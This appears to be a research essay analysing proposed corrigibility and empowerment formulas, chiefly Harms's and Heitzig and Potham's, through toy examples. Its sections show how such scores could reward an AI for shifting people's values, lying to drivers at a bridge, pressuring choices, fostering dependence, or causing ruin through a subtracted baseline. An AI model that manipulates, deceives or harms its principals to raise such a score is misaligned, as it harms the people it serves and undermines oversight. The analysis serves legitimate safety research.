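Oddly, the formula also considers different values for Alice without any difference in their causes, because x contains everything that influences her values. Byrnes's objection to treating people's choices as uncaused applies here. He adds that the better one can model a person, the less sense it makes to describe them as exercising their own agency.

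However, we can often say what would happen if something were different without explaining how it came to be different. An engineer can work out what a heating system would do with its thermostat set to 25 degrees without knowing who set it, because changing the setting doesn't alter the boiler. A taste for pizza may be separate enough from the rest of a person for the formula to make sense. Ana's love for her sister probably isn't, since it affects what she notices and remembers and whom she knows, so there may be no single answer to what she would do without it.

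A model trained on records of how people with many different values behave could supply some of the missing probabilities. It could predict, for example, what someone who wants to run a marathon usually does. But most people who want to run a marathon came to want it gradually, and they have the training and the friends that Ana lacks. The records are therefore better evidence for the 80% than for the 20%, and nobody can observe Ana herself with two different sets of values at the same moment.

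A researcher could get closer with an experiment, such as asking Alice to order for a guest who loves broccoli or paying Ana to plan a training schedule. People often act on values they don't share, as lawyers do for their clients, and how well they do it is evidence of their skill. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the goal were their own, because then they would probably try harder and give up less easily.

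Heitzig and Potham replace most of this evidence with assumptions about rationality and habits. In their 2025 equations, both can vary with the goal, so a designer could specify that Ana plans better for concerts than for races. In the 2026 version, the designer must also model how people adapt to what the AI has already done.

The indifference argument doesn't require this model to be accurate. If praising pizza changes only Alice's taste in the AI's model, the AI will gain nothing by praising it. But if the praise actually also makes her worse at ordering anything else, the AI will not count that loss.

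## Persuasion that the score still permits or rewards

Harms warned that, even with the sampling distribution Q fixed, an AI that maximised empowerment would change someone's values if doing so happened to raise their power in another way. He never claimed that fixing Q would make an AI averse to changing people's values.

Suppose Queen Alice already has perfect servants, so her power averaged over Q is 42.5. An AI arranges a summer of tastings with a pizza maker. By autumn, Alice reads every menu closely and always orders what she likes best, which raises her power to 50. She has also come to love pizza, which hardly interested her in spring. The 7.5-point gain comes entirely from her careful ordering, and it would have been the same if the tastings had made her love broccoli instead.

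The clearer menu would also raise her power to 50, without affecting her tastes. If both methods are certain to work, they get the same score, so the AI chooses between them based on small practical differences. If the menu has an 80% chance of working and the tastings have a 95% chance, her expected power is 48.5 with the menu and 49.6 with the tastings, so the AI holds the tastings. An AI that was averse to changing her values would give up the 1.1 points and use the menu.

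Heitzig and Potham's metric can reward persuasion in a similar way. In their model, β, the reliability of a person's choices, can depend on the situation. They point out that this gives their robot a reason to bring about situations that raise β. With two options, raising β from 3 to 5 increases a person's power from 0.86 to 0.98 bits. Sleep and quiet might raise β, but so might training that replaces a person's doubts with settled convictions.

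An AI can also raise the score by persuading people to rely on it. Someone who hands all their planning to an assistant may be able to reach more goals as long as the assistant keeps working, even if their own skills fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence. A power score could also lead to dependence, because it measures what people can do with the AI's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or even minimises human power. It would then have a reason to keep people capable of managing without it.

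### Pressure on actions

Of the three kinds of influence, action steering is the one that Harms's formula handles best. A commenter asked him why the AI wouldn't push Alice to order whatever was easiest to provide. Harms replied with an AI that forces her to order pizza whatever her values are. The action a that fits her values v and the action a′ that fits the comparison values v′ are then both an order for pizza, so the two terms of the formula are equal:

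power = average of v(pizza) − average of v(pizza) = 0

Pressure that works only some of the time reduces Alice's power in proportion to how often it works. If the AI pushes her into ordering pizza on one night in five, and she orders as before on the other nights, her power falls to 0.8 × 42.5 = 34. If a pushy cook is already doing this, the AI can raise her power from 34 to 42.5 by stopping him.

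However, the AI will accept this loss if it gains more elsewhere. Suppose the servants are still clumsy and will become reliable only if the kitchen can count on one pizza night in every five. Pressing Alice to order pizza on those nights raises her power from 23.4 to 34. She might happily agree to this, but the score is the same whether the AI asks her or frightens her into it.

In Heitzig and Potham's metric, pressuring a person can raise the score even without such a bargain. If a person wants one of three dishes and gets the right one with probability p, the sum over goals is 3p². If the AI makes the person order the same dish every time, the sum is 1. Pressure therefore raises the score for anyone who would otherwise choose correctly less than about 58% of the time. Heitzig and Potham's robot would choose a task itself for someone who often pressed the wrong button. The same arithmetic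 also rewards the robot for making that person always press a particular button.

### False beliefs that raise the score

Accurate beliefs usually help people get what they want, as when Alice works out her servants' perverse code. But a false belief can make a person's actions fit their values better. Suppose an AI tells Alice, falsely, that the kitchen will repeat tonight's order all week. She thinks harder and orders her favourite every time, so her power rises from 42.5 to 50. Harms's formula rewards this lie as much as the clearer menu.

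Heitzig and Potham found that their robot might mislead people about one another. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. The numbers in the example would fit two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge while hurrying to catch different trains.

| Anna | Ben | Anna's chance of catching her train | Ben's chance of catching his train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes on | Pushes on | 1/6 | 1/6 |
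| Pushes on | Gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| Gives way | Pushes on | 1/3 | 1 |
| Gives way | Gives way | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Both drivers are fully rational, and the robot can decide what each believes about the other. Each driver does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do, whether that is pushing on or giving way. If each is certain of what the other will do, and both are right, one pushes on and the other gives way. But if the robot convinces each driver that the other will push on, both give way. Each then expects a 1/3 chance of catching the train but actually has a 3/4 chance.

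With Heitzig and Potham's usual settings, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X small, where X is the square of a driver's chance of success in this example. Accurate beliefs give a sum of 1 + 9 = 10, and the two false beliefs give 16/9 + 16/9, or about 3.6, so the robot misleads both drivers. Misleading them also raises the average chance of success from 67% to 75%, and Heitzig and Potham say such an improvement might justify the manipulation. The driver who would have pushed on might disagree, since the lie lowers that driver's chance of success from 100% to 75%.

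The example gives each person only one goal, although Heitzig and Potham expect a similar effect when people have many goals and the encounter determines how much power they have afterwards. It also covers only one meeting. Once each driver has seen the other give way, the robot would find it harder to mislead them again. Still, the structure is common when people compete for something they could share.

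As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for the gap between what people expect others to do and what the robot predicts they will do. They propose measuring this gap by the "Shannon divergence" between the two forecasts, and repeated the suggestion in 2026. One common version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 bit for forecasts that completely contradict each other. At the bridge, each misled driver's forecast is wrong by 1 bit. Lying improves the robot's reward from −12.6 to −4.0, so the penalty must be at least 4.3 points per bit to cancel the gain from lying.

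A penalty of that size would dominate the reward in other situations. If two people can each reach any of a hundred goals with certainty, the robot's reward is only about 0.014 below its maximum. A misunderstanding of 0.01 bits between them would then lower the reward by more than the robot could still gain by increasing their power, so it might spend its time correcting harmless gossip.

The penalty also applies only to beliefs about how other people will behave, so it wouldn't cover the landlord's claim that there are no other flats to rent. The robot could also close the gap without correcting anyone's beliefs, by spreading a rumour that Ben is hostile to Anna and then making him hostile. Or it could close the gap by telling everyone what their neighbours are privately planning.

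### Where values end and beliefs begin

Suppose a shop sells a blue pair of shoes and a red one, and the red pair is better for the feet. Q gives equal weight to wanting blue shoes, wanting red shoes and wanting healthy feet, and scores each 1 if the customer would get what he wants. At first, the customer knows which pair is healthier, so he would succeed whichever of the three he wanted. An AI then persuades him that the blue pair is healthier.

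A power score keeps a person's beliefs fixed while varying their values. If the designers model "blue shoes are healthier" as a belief, the customer keeps that belief under all three sampled values. If they model the customer's new enthusiasm for blue shoes as a value, the sampled values replace it.

| Sampled value | What he buys if the model treats the claim as a belief | What he buys if the model treats it as a value |
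|---|---|---|
| Blue shoes | Blue | Blue |
| Red shoes | Red | Red |
| Healthy feet | Blue, and fails | Red, and succeeds |
| Average attainable utility | 2/3 | 1 |

If the claim counts as a belief in the model, the AI loses a third of its score for the lie, and the customer's power under Harms's formula falls from 0.44 to 0.22. If the claim counts as a value, the AI loses nothing and the customer's power stays at 0.44.

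Misclassifying the claim can also remove the AI's reward for honesty. If the customer had been wrong about the shoes from the start, correcting him would raise the average from 2/3 to 1, but only if the model classified his mistake as a belief. If the model classified it as a taste for blue, the AI would gain nothing by correcting him.

One could separate beliefs from values by asking whether a claim has a right answer, but some claims are hard to classify this way. The question of which shoes are healthier has a right answer, so it belongs with beliefs. Ana's assistant persuaded her that a good recording would suit her sister's wedding better than her own playing, which could be a value or a belief. If it is a value, persuading her is neutral. If it is a belief, anyone who wants the best possible wedding will act on it, and the AI's model has to include an answer to whether recordings suit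 weddings better. The designers would then be scoring Ana's power partly by their own taste, or the AI's.

The answer matters less when persuasion works mainly through factual claims, as it seemed to in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the AI's model has to keep values and beliefs apart, and Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI may not represent people's preferences and beliefs separately. Separating them does little to help a system learn to predict Alice's orders, since she might order pizza because she loves it or because she thinks the cake is stale. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI's planning might not look like an attempt to influence anyone's mind, even if it has that effect. Designers would therefore have to impose the separation themselves and check that the AI's model maintains it.

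### A penalty for changed values

Harms wanted to discourage brainwashing even when it left people more powerful, so he multiplied empowerment by a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × similarity of P(V | π) and P(V | π₀)

P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the principal might actually hold if the AI follows policy π, and P(V | π₀) does the same for the null policy. The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. As an example of such a measure, he gives

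similarity = exp(−KL), where KL = sum, over all values v, of P(v | π) × ln[P(v | π) / P(v | π₀)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

Suppose Alice would be equally likely to prefer pizza or cake if the AI did nothing, and the AI's policy makes her 90% likely to prefer pizza. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

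and the similarity is about 0.69. The AI loses 31% of its score for changing her tastes, but it still comes out ahead if the change increases empowerment by 45% or more.

When the servants are clumsy, training them has an empowerment of 19.1. Suppose the AI could also hold its tastings, which would make Alice order perfectly and increase empowerment to 26.6, but would shift her tastes from 50/50 to 90/10. The score would be 26.6 × 0.69 = 18.4, so the AI would only train the servants. But if the training had just an 80% chance of working, it would score 15.3. The AI would then hold the tastings if they also gave the servants enough practice to guarantee success.

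Harms chose a product because he saw no obvious way to say how much empowerment should offset a given change in values. But multiplying also fixes that tradeoff, and makes it depend on how settled the person's values are. If Alice would otherwise be equally likely to prefer cake or pizza, the similarity can't fall below 0.5, so a policy that makes her certain to prefer pizza still raises the score if it more than doubles empowerment. If she would otherwise be 99% likely to prefer cake, making her 99% likely to prefer pizza reduces the score by about 99%. The penalty for changing someone's values is therefore much smaller when they are undecided, which is probably when they are easiest to sway.

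The product also gives a harmful policy a better score if it changes the principal's values. For a policy with an empowerment of −10, that change raises the score from −10 to −6.9. An AI that could score 0 by doing nothing would choose neither version, but a designer who used the formula to rank flawed policies during training would reward the worse one.

Harms also used the similarity to define manipulation:

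manipulation(π) = (1 + power lost) / similarity − 1

where the power lost is 0 if the policy doesn't reduce power. Forcing Alice to order pizza when she has perfect servants scores 42.5 on this measure, even though her tastes stay the same. Shifting her tastes from 50/50 to 90/10 without affecting her power scores about 0.44. The lie about the kitchen repeating her order scores 0, because it raises her power and leaves her values alone. By this definition, lying to someone for their own good isn't manipulation.

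### Lessons, defences and the choice of baseline

Harms described the similarity factor as crude and said he didn't know a better one. It treats changes in values that people would welcome the same as changes they would resent. If a conversation about the history of philosophy changes what somebody cares about, the factor falls just as it would after an advertising campaign. An AI might therefore avoid such conversations. Harms feared that the AI might even brainwash its principal into unlearning any values they had developed because of it.

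A reader pointed out that the factor also discourages an AI from protecting people against others. Suppose a propagandist would shift Alice's tastes from 50/50 to 90/10 if the AI did nothing. If the AI stops the propagandist, Alice stays at 50/50, which departs from the 90/10 baseline, so the similarity is 0.60. If the AI lets the propaganda run, the similarity is 1. Harms agreed and said the problem was even worse, because the AI couldn't let Alice defend herself with a general tool it had given her, such as a fortress, and in the limit it might manipulate her on the propagandist's behalf.

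The same thing could happen without a propagandist. If an AI did nothing for years, its principal would probably switch it off and build another. If that replacement would have gradually changed the principal's values, the real AI has a reason to change them in the same way. And if every AI reasons this way, it becomes more likely that the replacement would have changed the principal's values.

Harms replied by comparing the AI's policy with a brief pause in which it does nothing. He imagined an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and freezes for that minute with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰. The baseline is then what the principal would value if the AI had just frozen, which is almost exactly what they value now. An AI with this baseline could build Alice a fortress on request. It would also have no reason to imitate a replacement, since nobody would have time to build a new AI within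 the minute.

But the shorter baseline barely penalizes gradual manipulation. Suppose an AI moves Alice from 50/50 to 90/10 in forty steps of one percentage point each, and compares each step with what she would value if it had paused. The similarity is never below 0.999, and the product of all forty factors is about 0.99. Making the same shift in one step would have lowered the AI's score by 31%, while the gradual shift lowers it by about 1%. Harms had considered spreading a penalty for manipulation over a period around the present. That would catch more slow campaigns, but a period long enough to catch a campaign lasting years would also bring back the problems of the long baseline.

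The factor also requires the AI to estimate the principal's actual values, which the power score was designed to avoid. The reader who raised the problem of defence was disappointed, because they had expected corrigibility to make understanding human values unnecessary. Harms accepted that an AI using his formula would need at least a rough understanding of those values to avoid disrupting them, but he still thought designers wouldn't have to supply it in advance.

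Another reader suggested letting each instruction authorise a normal amount of influence. If Alice asks an AI to teach her philosophy, it could compare ways of teaching her and avoid any that would change her values much more, or much less, than such teaching usually does. Harms found this promising but worried that a propagandist might offer the AI resources in return for instilling particular values. The AI could accept and let the propagandist choose the direction of its influence while keeping the total amount normal.

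### Definitions that need more than an incentive

A power score is meant to prevent manipulation by changing what the AI gains from it. Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as only one of four things that a definition of manipulation might include, along with intent, covertness and harm. They argue that an incentive is neither sufficient for manipulation, because an AI may never learn to act on it, nor necessary, because an AI with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. They use "intent" to mean that the AI's behaviour reflects planning about its effects, without attributing a human kind of mind to it.

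Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. The table applies this distinction, a power score and Harms's similarity factor to several cases.

| Case | Effect on power score | Effect on similarity factor | By awareness and agreement |
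|---|---|---|---|
| A seller refuses to leave until the householder signs | Falls | Little or none | Coercion |
| Months of praise in a feed make a man want a watch, without his noticing | None | Falls | Manipulation |
| A landlord lies about other flats | Falls | Little or none | Manipulation |
| A robot misleads both drivers at the bridge | Rises | Little or none | Manipulation |
| A student asks for a philosophy course and changes her values | Rises if she chooses better afterwards | Falls | Persuasion |

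Neither formula matches the last column. Multiplying the two formulas would penalise the hidden praise, but it would also penalise the philosophy course and still reward the robot for misleading the drivers.

A score based on effects has the advantage that it can penalize manipulation that a rule against lying would allow. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can manipulate, as when someone describes real plane crashes to keep another person off a flight. A power score would count such persuasion against the AI if the persuasion made people give up goals they could have reached by flying.

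Harm is hard to define without taking sides on which changes in a person are good. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out tutoring software that chooses the order of maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe. They suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the result. The earlier answer seems more reliable, because a person who had been brainwashed would also approve afterwards.

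Carey and Everitt define control by an AI's behaviour and its consequences, which researchers can test without access to the AI's internal workings. They leave out intent, which is hard to measure. They also require the human to stay vigilant, which rules out threats, lies and withheld information that would stop the human from shutting the AI down when necessary.

Carey and Everitt also describe a method with the same weakness that Harms found in his own. Under *causal indifference*, an AI chooses its actions as if they couldn't affect whether the human asks it to shut down. It then has no reason to influence the request, but it also has no reason to make sure the human is properly informed. Requiring vigilance fixes this, but the definition of vigilance uses the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead.

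*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores truthfulness separately from deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, avoiding large side effects, and the task itself. It ranks these five scores strictly, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of truthfulness. Under Harms's product, a 45% gain in empowerment could offset a large change in someone's values. A strict ranking rules out that trade-off, but a truthfulness score wouldn't discourage the AI from praising pizza all summer, because it can do so without saying anything false.

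Research published in 2026 often defines manipulation by how it changes people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, with deception as a special case. By this definition, the robot manipulates the drivers even though their average chance of success improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. How to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence remains unsettled.

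An AI can't apply these definitions by comparing what people would do before and after a conversation. A fair argument and a clever trick may leave someone with the same beliefs, tastes and skills. The person would then act the same way after either conversation under every sampled value, so a power score would rate the two equally.

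## How the subtracted baseline rewards ruin

Harms withdrew his formula because, as he showed in November 2025, an AI could score well by following people's orders when the orders went against their values and wrecking the world when the orders fitted their values. People mostly order what they want, so an AI that maximised the score would mostly wreck the world.

The problem comes from the baseline, which the formula subtracts from another average to calculate power. An AI can increase the difference by serving people well, which raises the first average, or by making things worse in the situations the baseline covers, which lowers the baseline.

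### Comparing the order with the person

Harms made two simplifications to expose the problem. He assumed that a person's action reveals exactly which values it came from, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it chooses. The AI then has two pieces of information: the values it reads directly from the person, as the servants read Queen Alice's face, and the values that the order expresses. Its policy is a rule, f, that turns this pair into an outcome, and the formula becomes

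power = average of v(f(v′, v)) − average of v(f(v′, v′))

where v and v′ are independent draws from the sampling distribution Q. The first entry in f is what the AI reads directly, and the second is what the order expresses. In both averages, v rates the outcome.

In the first average, the order and the person's values are drawn separately, so they usually differ, while in the second they always match. If the AI sees that they differ, the situation can only belong to the first average, so the AI does best by obeying. If they match, a bad outcome lowers the second average, which the formula subtracts.

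Harms had expected the AI to obey in both cases, though he had some doubts about the subtracted term. The AI can't see v in the second average, so he reasoned that it couldn't do much to bring about outcomes that score low under v in particular, and that neglecting orders could lower the first average. But the AI doesn't need to know v to bring about such outcomes if nearly every value function in Q gives low scores to the same things.

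### The smallest case

Harms argues from the formula alone, but a case with two equally likely value functions and three outcomes is enough to show the effect. Suppose outcome A is a house by the sea, B is a house in the mountains, and Ruin leaves the whole country uninhabitable.

| Value function | A | B | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| v2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An obedient AI gives people the house they order. The other AI chooses Ruin when the order matches the values it reads, and otherwise gives people the house they order. The next table shows the first rating minus the second for each possible pair of draws.

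| v, v′ | Obedient AI | AI that chooses Ruin on a match |
|---|---|---|
| v1, v1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| v1, v2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| v2, v1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| v2, v2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, the order comes from v1 but the AI reads v2. Both AIs provide the seaside house, which v1 rates at 1. In the subtracted term, the order comes from v2 and the AI reads v2. The obedient AI provides the mountain house, which v1 rates at 0, while the other AI chooses Ruin, which v1 rates at −1.

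The destructive AI therefore scores twice as high. A real person who likes the sea and asks for the seaside house gets Ruin, because the order matches their values. The same happens to someone who likes the mountains and asks for the mountain house. The AI behaves well only when people ask for a house that doesn't match their values.

Nothing else in Harms's measure of corrigibility prevents this. Subtracting the expected power under the null policy is harmless, because the AI's choice of policy can't change what would have happened if it had done nothing. But that choice does determine the second average inside the power formula. The similarity factor doesn't help, since an AI can wreck the country without first changing anybody's values.

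### What the AI chooses on a match

The table also suggests a general rule. When v and v′ are the same, the two ratings are equal and cancel, however good or bad the outcome is. The person's own opinion of what happens on a match therefore drops out of the score. Everyone else's opinion still counts, with a minus sign. If the AI reads v′ and the order agrees, it gets the highest score by choosing the outcome that minimises

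sum, over every v other than v′, of Q(v) × v(outcome)

This outcome has the lowest Q-weighted score across all the other sampled values. Harms states the result in words, and the sum follows from his simplified formula.

In the smallest case, if the AI reads v1 and the order agrees with it, only v2's ratings affect the AI's choice. They are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for Ruin, so the AI chooses Ruin. If Ruin were impossible, the AI would provide A, the seaside house that the person ordered, but only because A would then have the lowest v2 rating.

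Shared dislikes matter more when there are more value functions. Suppose there are N equally likely value functions, and each assigns 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other favourites and −1 to Ruin. Obedience scores 1 − 1/N, and choosing Ruin on a match scores 2 − 2/N, which is twice as much. With a hundred value functions, the scores are 0.99 and 1.98.

A designer could prevent this by choosing a Q in which shared dislikes cancel out. If Q contains the opposite of every value function, with equal weight, then every outcome has an average rating of zero. The AI can't lower the second average, so its best policy is to obey. But such a Q would give as much weight to wanting a famine as to wanting to prevent one. Harms weights value functions by simplicity, and the opposites may need slightly longer descriptions. If "the reverse of" adds one bit and each bit halves the weight, the opposites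 count half as much and the ratings no longer cancel.

Even a small imbalance in average ratings can be enough to reward ruin. Suppose Q contains a million equally likely value functions, with ratings from −100 to 100, and people's actions reveal exactly which one they hold. Two independent draws then match only once in a million times, so obeying when they match adds almost nothing to the first average. Even if the person rates their favourite at 100 and ruin at −100, the AI gains by choosing ruin if ruin's average rating across Q is more than 0.0002 points below the favourite's.

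Making Q more realistic can therefore make the formula more dangerous. A designer might reasonably replace wildly varied value functions with ones that people could plausibly hold. But people who disagree about houses and dinners mostly agree about pain, hunger and the death of their children. Harms concluded that an AI that maximised the formula would try to bring about whatever a being with typical values would recoil from. He mentioned torture as a possibility, and thought the AI might also try to do the same to aliens.

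### Why Alice's dinner looked safe

In Alice's kitchen, each dish has an average rating of zero across Q, so the second average is zero whatever the servants bring. They gain nothing by serving something bad, and can improve their score only by carrying out orders more accurately.

This changes if the kitchen also has a rotten fish that every value function in Q rates at −100. Alice never orders it, and her ratings for broccoli, cake and pizza vary as before. She still orders her favourite 90% of the time. The servants can tell from her face which dish is her favourite, and they bring the fish whenever she orders that dish. Otherwise, they bring what she ordered.

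In the first average, the order and her face agree a third of the time, so the average rating is

1/3 × (−100) + 2/3 × 42.5 = −5

In the second average, they agree 90% of the time. The dishes she receives the rest of the time average zero, so the second average is −90. Her power is −5 − (−90) = 85, twice the 42.5 that perfectly obedient servants would give her. Yet the real Alice would eat rotten fish nine nights out of ten and get a dish she had ordered by mistake on the tenth.

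The off switch example hides the flaw in a different way. Each value function assigns 100 to one setting of the AI, on or off, and −100 to the other. Suppose both also assign −100 to some disaster. If someone wants the AI off and presses the switch, the other value function assigns −100 to shutdown, so the AI can't find an outcome with a lower value under that function, and obedience and disaster both score 100.

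That tie disappears if people care less about the switch than about avoiding the disaster. If the two ratings are 50 and −50, obedience scores 50 and causing the disaster on a match scores 75. The switch would then turn the AI off only for someone who pressed it while wanting the AI to stay on.

### A flaw that appears as the AI improves

An AI can't follow the destructive policy unless it can read a person's values separately from their orders. Suppose that in the smallest case it reads the values correctly with probability q, and otherwise reads the wrong value function. If it chooses Ruin whenever its reading matches the order, it scores 1.5q − 0.5, compared with 0.5 for obedience.

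| Probability of reading the person correctly | Score for obedience | Score for choosing Ruin on an apparent match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Ruin becomes the better choice when q rises above two-thirds, though the exact threshold depends on the ratings. Below that point, an AI that maximised the formula would obey every order, and a developer who tested it might reasonably conclude that the formula worked. The same formula and training could therefore produce good behaviour in a weak system and catastrophic behaviour in a stronger one.

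The research plan by Potham and Harms includes a test of whether corrigibility remains stable as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a test is useful, but it would not reveal the flaw if all the models were below the threshold.

Harms raised a related concern when he withdrew the formula. He compared an AI to a grinding engine. An engineer who adjusts parts until the noise stops may not have fixed the fault. The engineer can find out by running the engine, but running a very capable AI could cause an irreversible disaster. Harms now expects developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before an AI is reliably corrigible, unless they have a better theory of how minds work.

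### Dropping the baseline

The obvious fix is to drop the second average and score the AI only on the first. In the smallest case, obedience then scores 1. Choosing Ruin on a match scores 0, because the half of the draws that match receive −1 and the other half receive 1. The AI can no longer gain by making an outcome worse.

Servants who watch Alice's face and ignore her orders still score 0. Heitzig and Potham's metric also doesn't subtract this kind of baseline, so an AI can't score higher by making people's goals less achievable.

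However, dropping the baseline gives an AI credit for satisfying common tastes even when the person has no influence at all. Suppose again that Q is 90% pizza lovers and 10% cake lovers, with ratings of 100 and −100. Servants who bring pizza every night, whatever anyone orders, score 0 with the baseline. Without it, they score 80, while perfectly obedient servants score 100.

The AI would act on those common tastes whenever an order was unclear. If pizza lovers and cake lovers were equally likely to mumble, the servants would respond to a mumble by bringing pizza. Harms worried about a more serious case, in which most value functions in Q favor having the AI gather power on the person's behalf. The AI might then respond to an ambiguous instruction by gathering power until the person explained what they meant. It would still have a reason to help the person explain, since a clearer instruction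 allows a higher score.

One reader thought this repair might be good enough. He interpreted "values" as fairly short-term goals and suggested replacing Q with a learned estimate of which short-term goals people tend to have. This would probably make gathering power less attractive, because controlling a power station does little to help an AI serve someone who wants a report by Friday. But the designers would still have to set the estimate in advance, and it would give very little weight to unusual goals, which are the ones an AI is most likely to misunderstand.

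### Adding another random draw

Harms also considered keeping the baseline but drawing a third value function, v*, from Q. In the second average, the order would still come from v′, but the world would respond directly to v*:

power* = average of v(f(v′, v)) − average of v(f(v*, v′))

In both averages, the order and the values that the AI reads now come from separate draws. They therefore match no more often in the second average than in the first, so the AI can't use a match to tell the averages apart.

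Obedience still scores 0.5 in the smallest case. If the AI chooses Ruin on a match, the first average is 0, as before. In the second average, half the draws now match and receive −1, and the rest produce a house worth 0.5 on average under v. The second average is −0.25, so the policy scores 0.25, which is less than obedience scores.

But the minus sign is still there, and the AI can exploit it in another way. For each order, the best outcome under this formula is the one with the largest value of

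rating by the value function that gave the order − average rating across Q

Ruin scores 0 on this measure because everybody hates it equally. An outcome that the person likes and everyone else hates scores very well.

Suppose the AI has two more options. A′ is a seaside house slightly worse than A, and building it makes the mountains uninhabitable. B′ is a mountain house slightly worse than B, and building it makes the coast uninhabitable.

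| Value function | A | B | A′ | B′ | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| v2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |

If someone orders the seaside house, providing A scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average rating of A′ is (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05, so providing A′ scores 0.9 − (−0.05) = 0.95. The AI gives the person a slightly worse house and destroys the mountains because this raises the value of the order relative to what a random value function would have ordered.

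The next table compares three policies under each formula.

| Policy | Original formula | Baseline dropped | Extra draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide A or B as ordered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose Ruin on a match and otherwise obey | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Provide A′ instead of A, and B′ instead of B | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Only the formula without a baseline ranks ordinary obedience first. Hiding people's values from the AI would not have fixed the original formula, because the policy in the last row never uses what the AI reads from the person's face. That policy would still score 0.95 under the original formula if the AI could see only orders.

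The damage is easy to overlook because the principal loses only 0.1. But other people live in the mountains, and the score does not count them unless they are principals too. The principal could also come to prefer the mountains after the AI has destroyed them. The score is intended to keep people able to pursue many different values, but here it would reward the AI for eliminating the alternatives to their current choice.

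Harms did not use this example, but he made a similar point in 2024, that an AI could increase empowerment by making each value function dislike the worlds that other value functions would choose. He wasn't sure how worried to be about the subtracted term and wrote that it probably needed more thought. When he proposed the extra draw in 2025, he himself objected that it made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't cleanly capture what "power" means.

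### Why the designers can't cut the causal link

In a footnote, Harms rejected what may seem a simpler assumption, that the AI can read people's values only through their actions. This would mean deleting every route in the causal graph from Values to the AI's behaviour that doesn't pass through Actions.

His reason was that the AI has to act in the real world, where the link exists. A person's face, tone of voice and past messages carry information about what they want. If designers choose a policy using a model without this link, they can't know what the policy will do when it receives that information. They might select servants who seem obedient in a palace where Alice's face is always blank, then send them to work for the real Alice.

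Harms proposed that designers instead train the AI to ignore what it can tell about a person's values. The extra draw is an attempt to do this through the score. The AI can still see Alice's face, but the score gives it no reason to respond to what it sees.

### Discarding the formula

Harms adopted neither repair. He wrote that the most appropriate response was to "halt, melt, and catch fire" and to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He also advised extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to represent human values, even hypothetical ones. A sign error can turn a system aimed at helping people into one aimed at harming them, and Harms considered his own mistake very weak evidence that such errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

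He kept the broader proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only overriding aim. The algebra doesn't undermine that proposal, because the flaw is in one attempt to define power. But he had become more doubtful that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers make it fully corrigible. He had pictured this process as a ball rolling towards the bottom of a basin. He now pointed out that two AIs might behave almost equally well but have very different internal structures, so improving one might mean building an almost entirely new system. Such a large change could also make the AI less corrigible.

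Harms found the flaw by accident, about seventeen months after publishing the formula, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the other researchers who had read the essays seemed to have noticed it. He acknowledged that few people had checked the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no colleague at MIRI had examined it seriously.

A computer could have found the problem quickly by scoring every policy in the smallest case. There, the AI can read either of two value functions and receive either of two orders, which makes four situations. With three possible outcomes in each, there are 3⁴ = 81 policies, and the destructive one scores highest. The hard part was choosing the right case. Harms had worked through a dinner example with no universally hated dish, and the same search on that example would have found nothing wrong.

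### Repairs that readers proposed

Someone replying to Harms suggested turning the episode into an exercise where readers would see the formula and the reasons for hope, then look for the flaw themselves. Others tried to fix the formula. Around January 2026, a reader who had reviewed the essays expected a plausible fix existed and hoped somebody would test it. He offered two versions in brief notation that leaves some room for interpretation.

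One version divides the subtracted term by two. The reader thought this would stop the AI from ruining the universe, although the AI might still accumulate resources and hand them to the user. If the change means halving Harms's second average, obedience outscores Ruin in the smallest case. Obedience scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and choosing Ruin on a match scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

Halving the subtracted baseline fails when there are more than three value functions. With four equally likely ones, each rating its own favourite at 1, the other three favourites at 0 and Ruin at −1, obedience scores 0.875. Choosing Ruin on a match gives a first average of 0.5 and a second of −1, so subtracting half the second from the first gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The two policies tie when there are three value functions. Subtracting a smaller fraction would only raise the number of value functions at which the problem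 returns.

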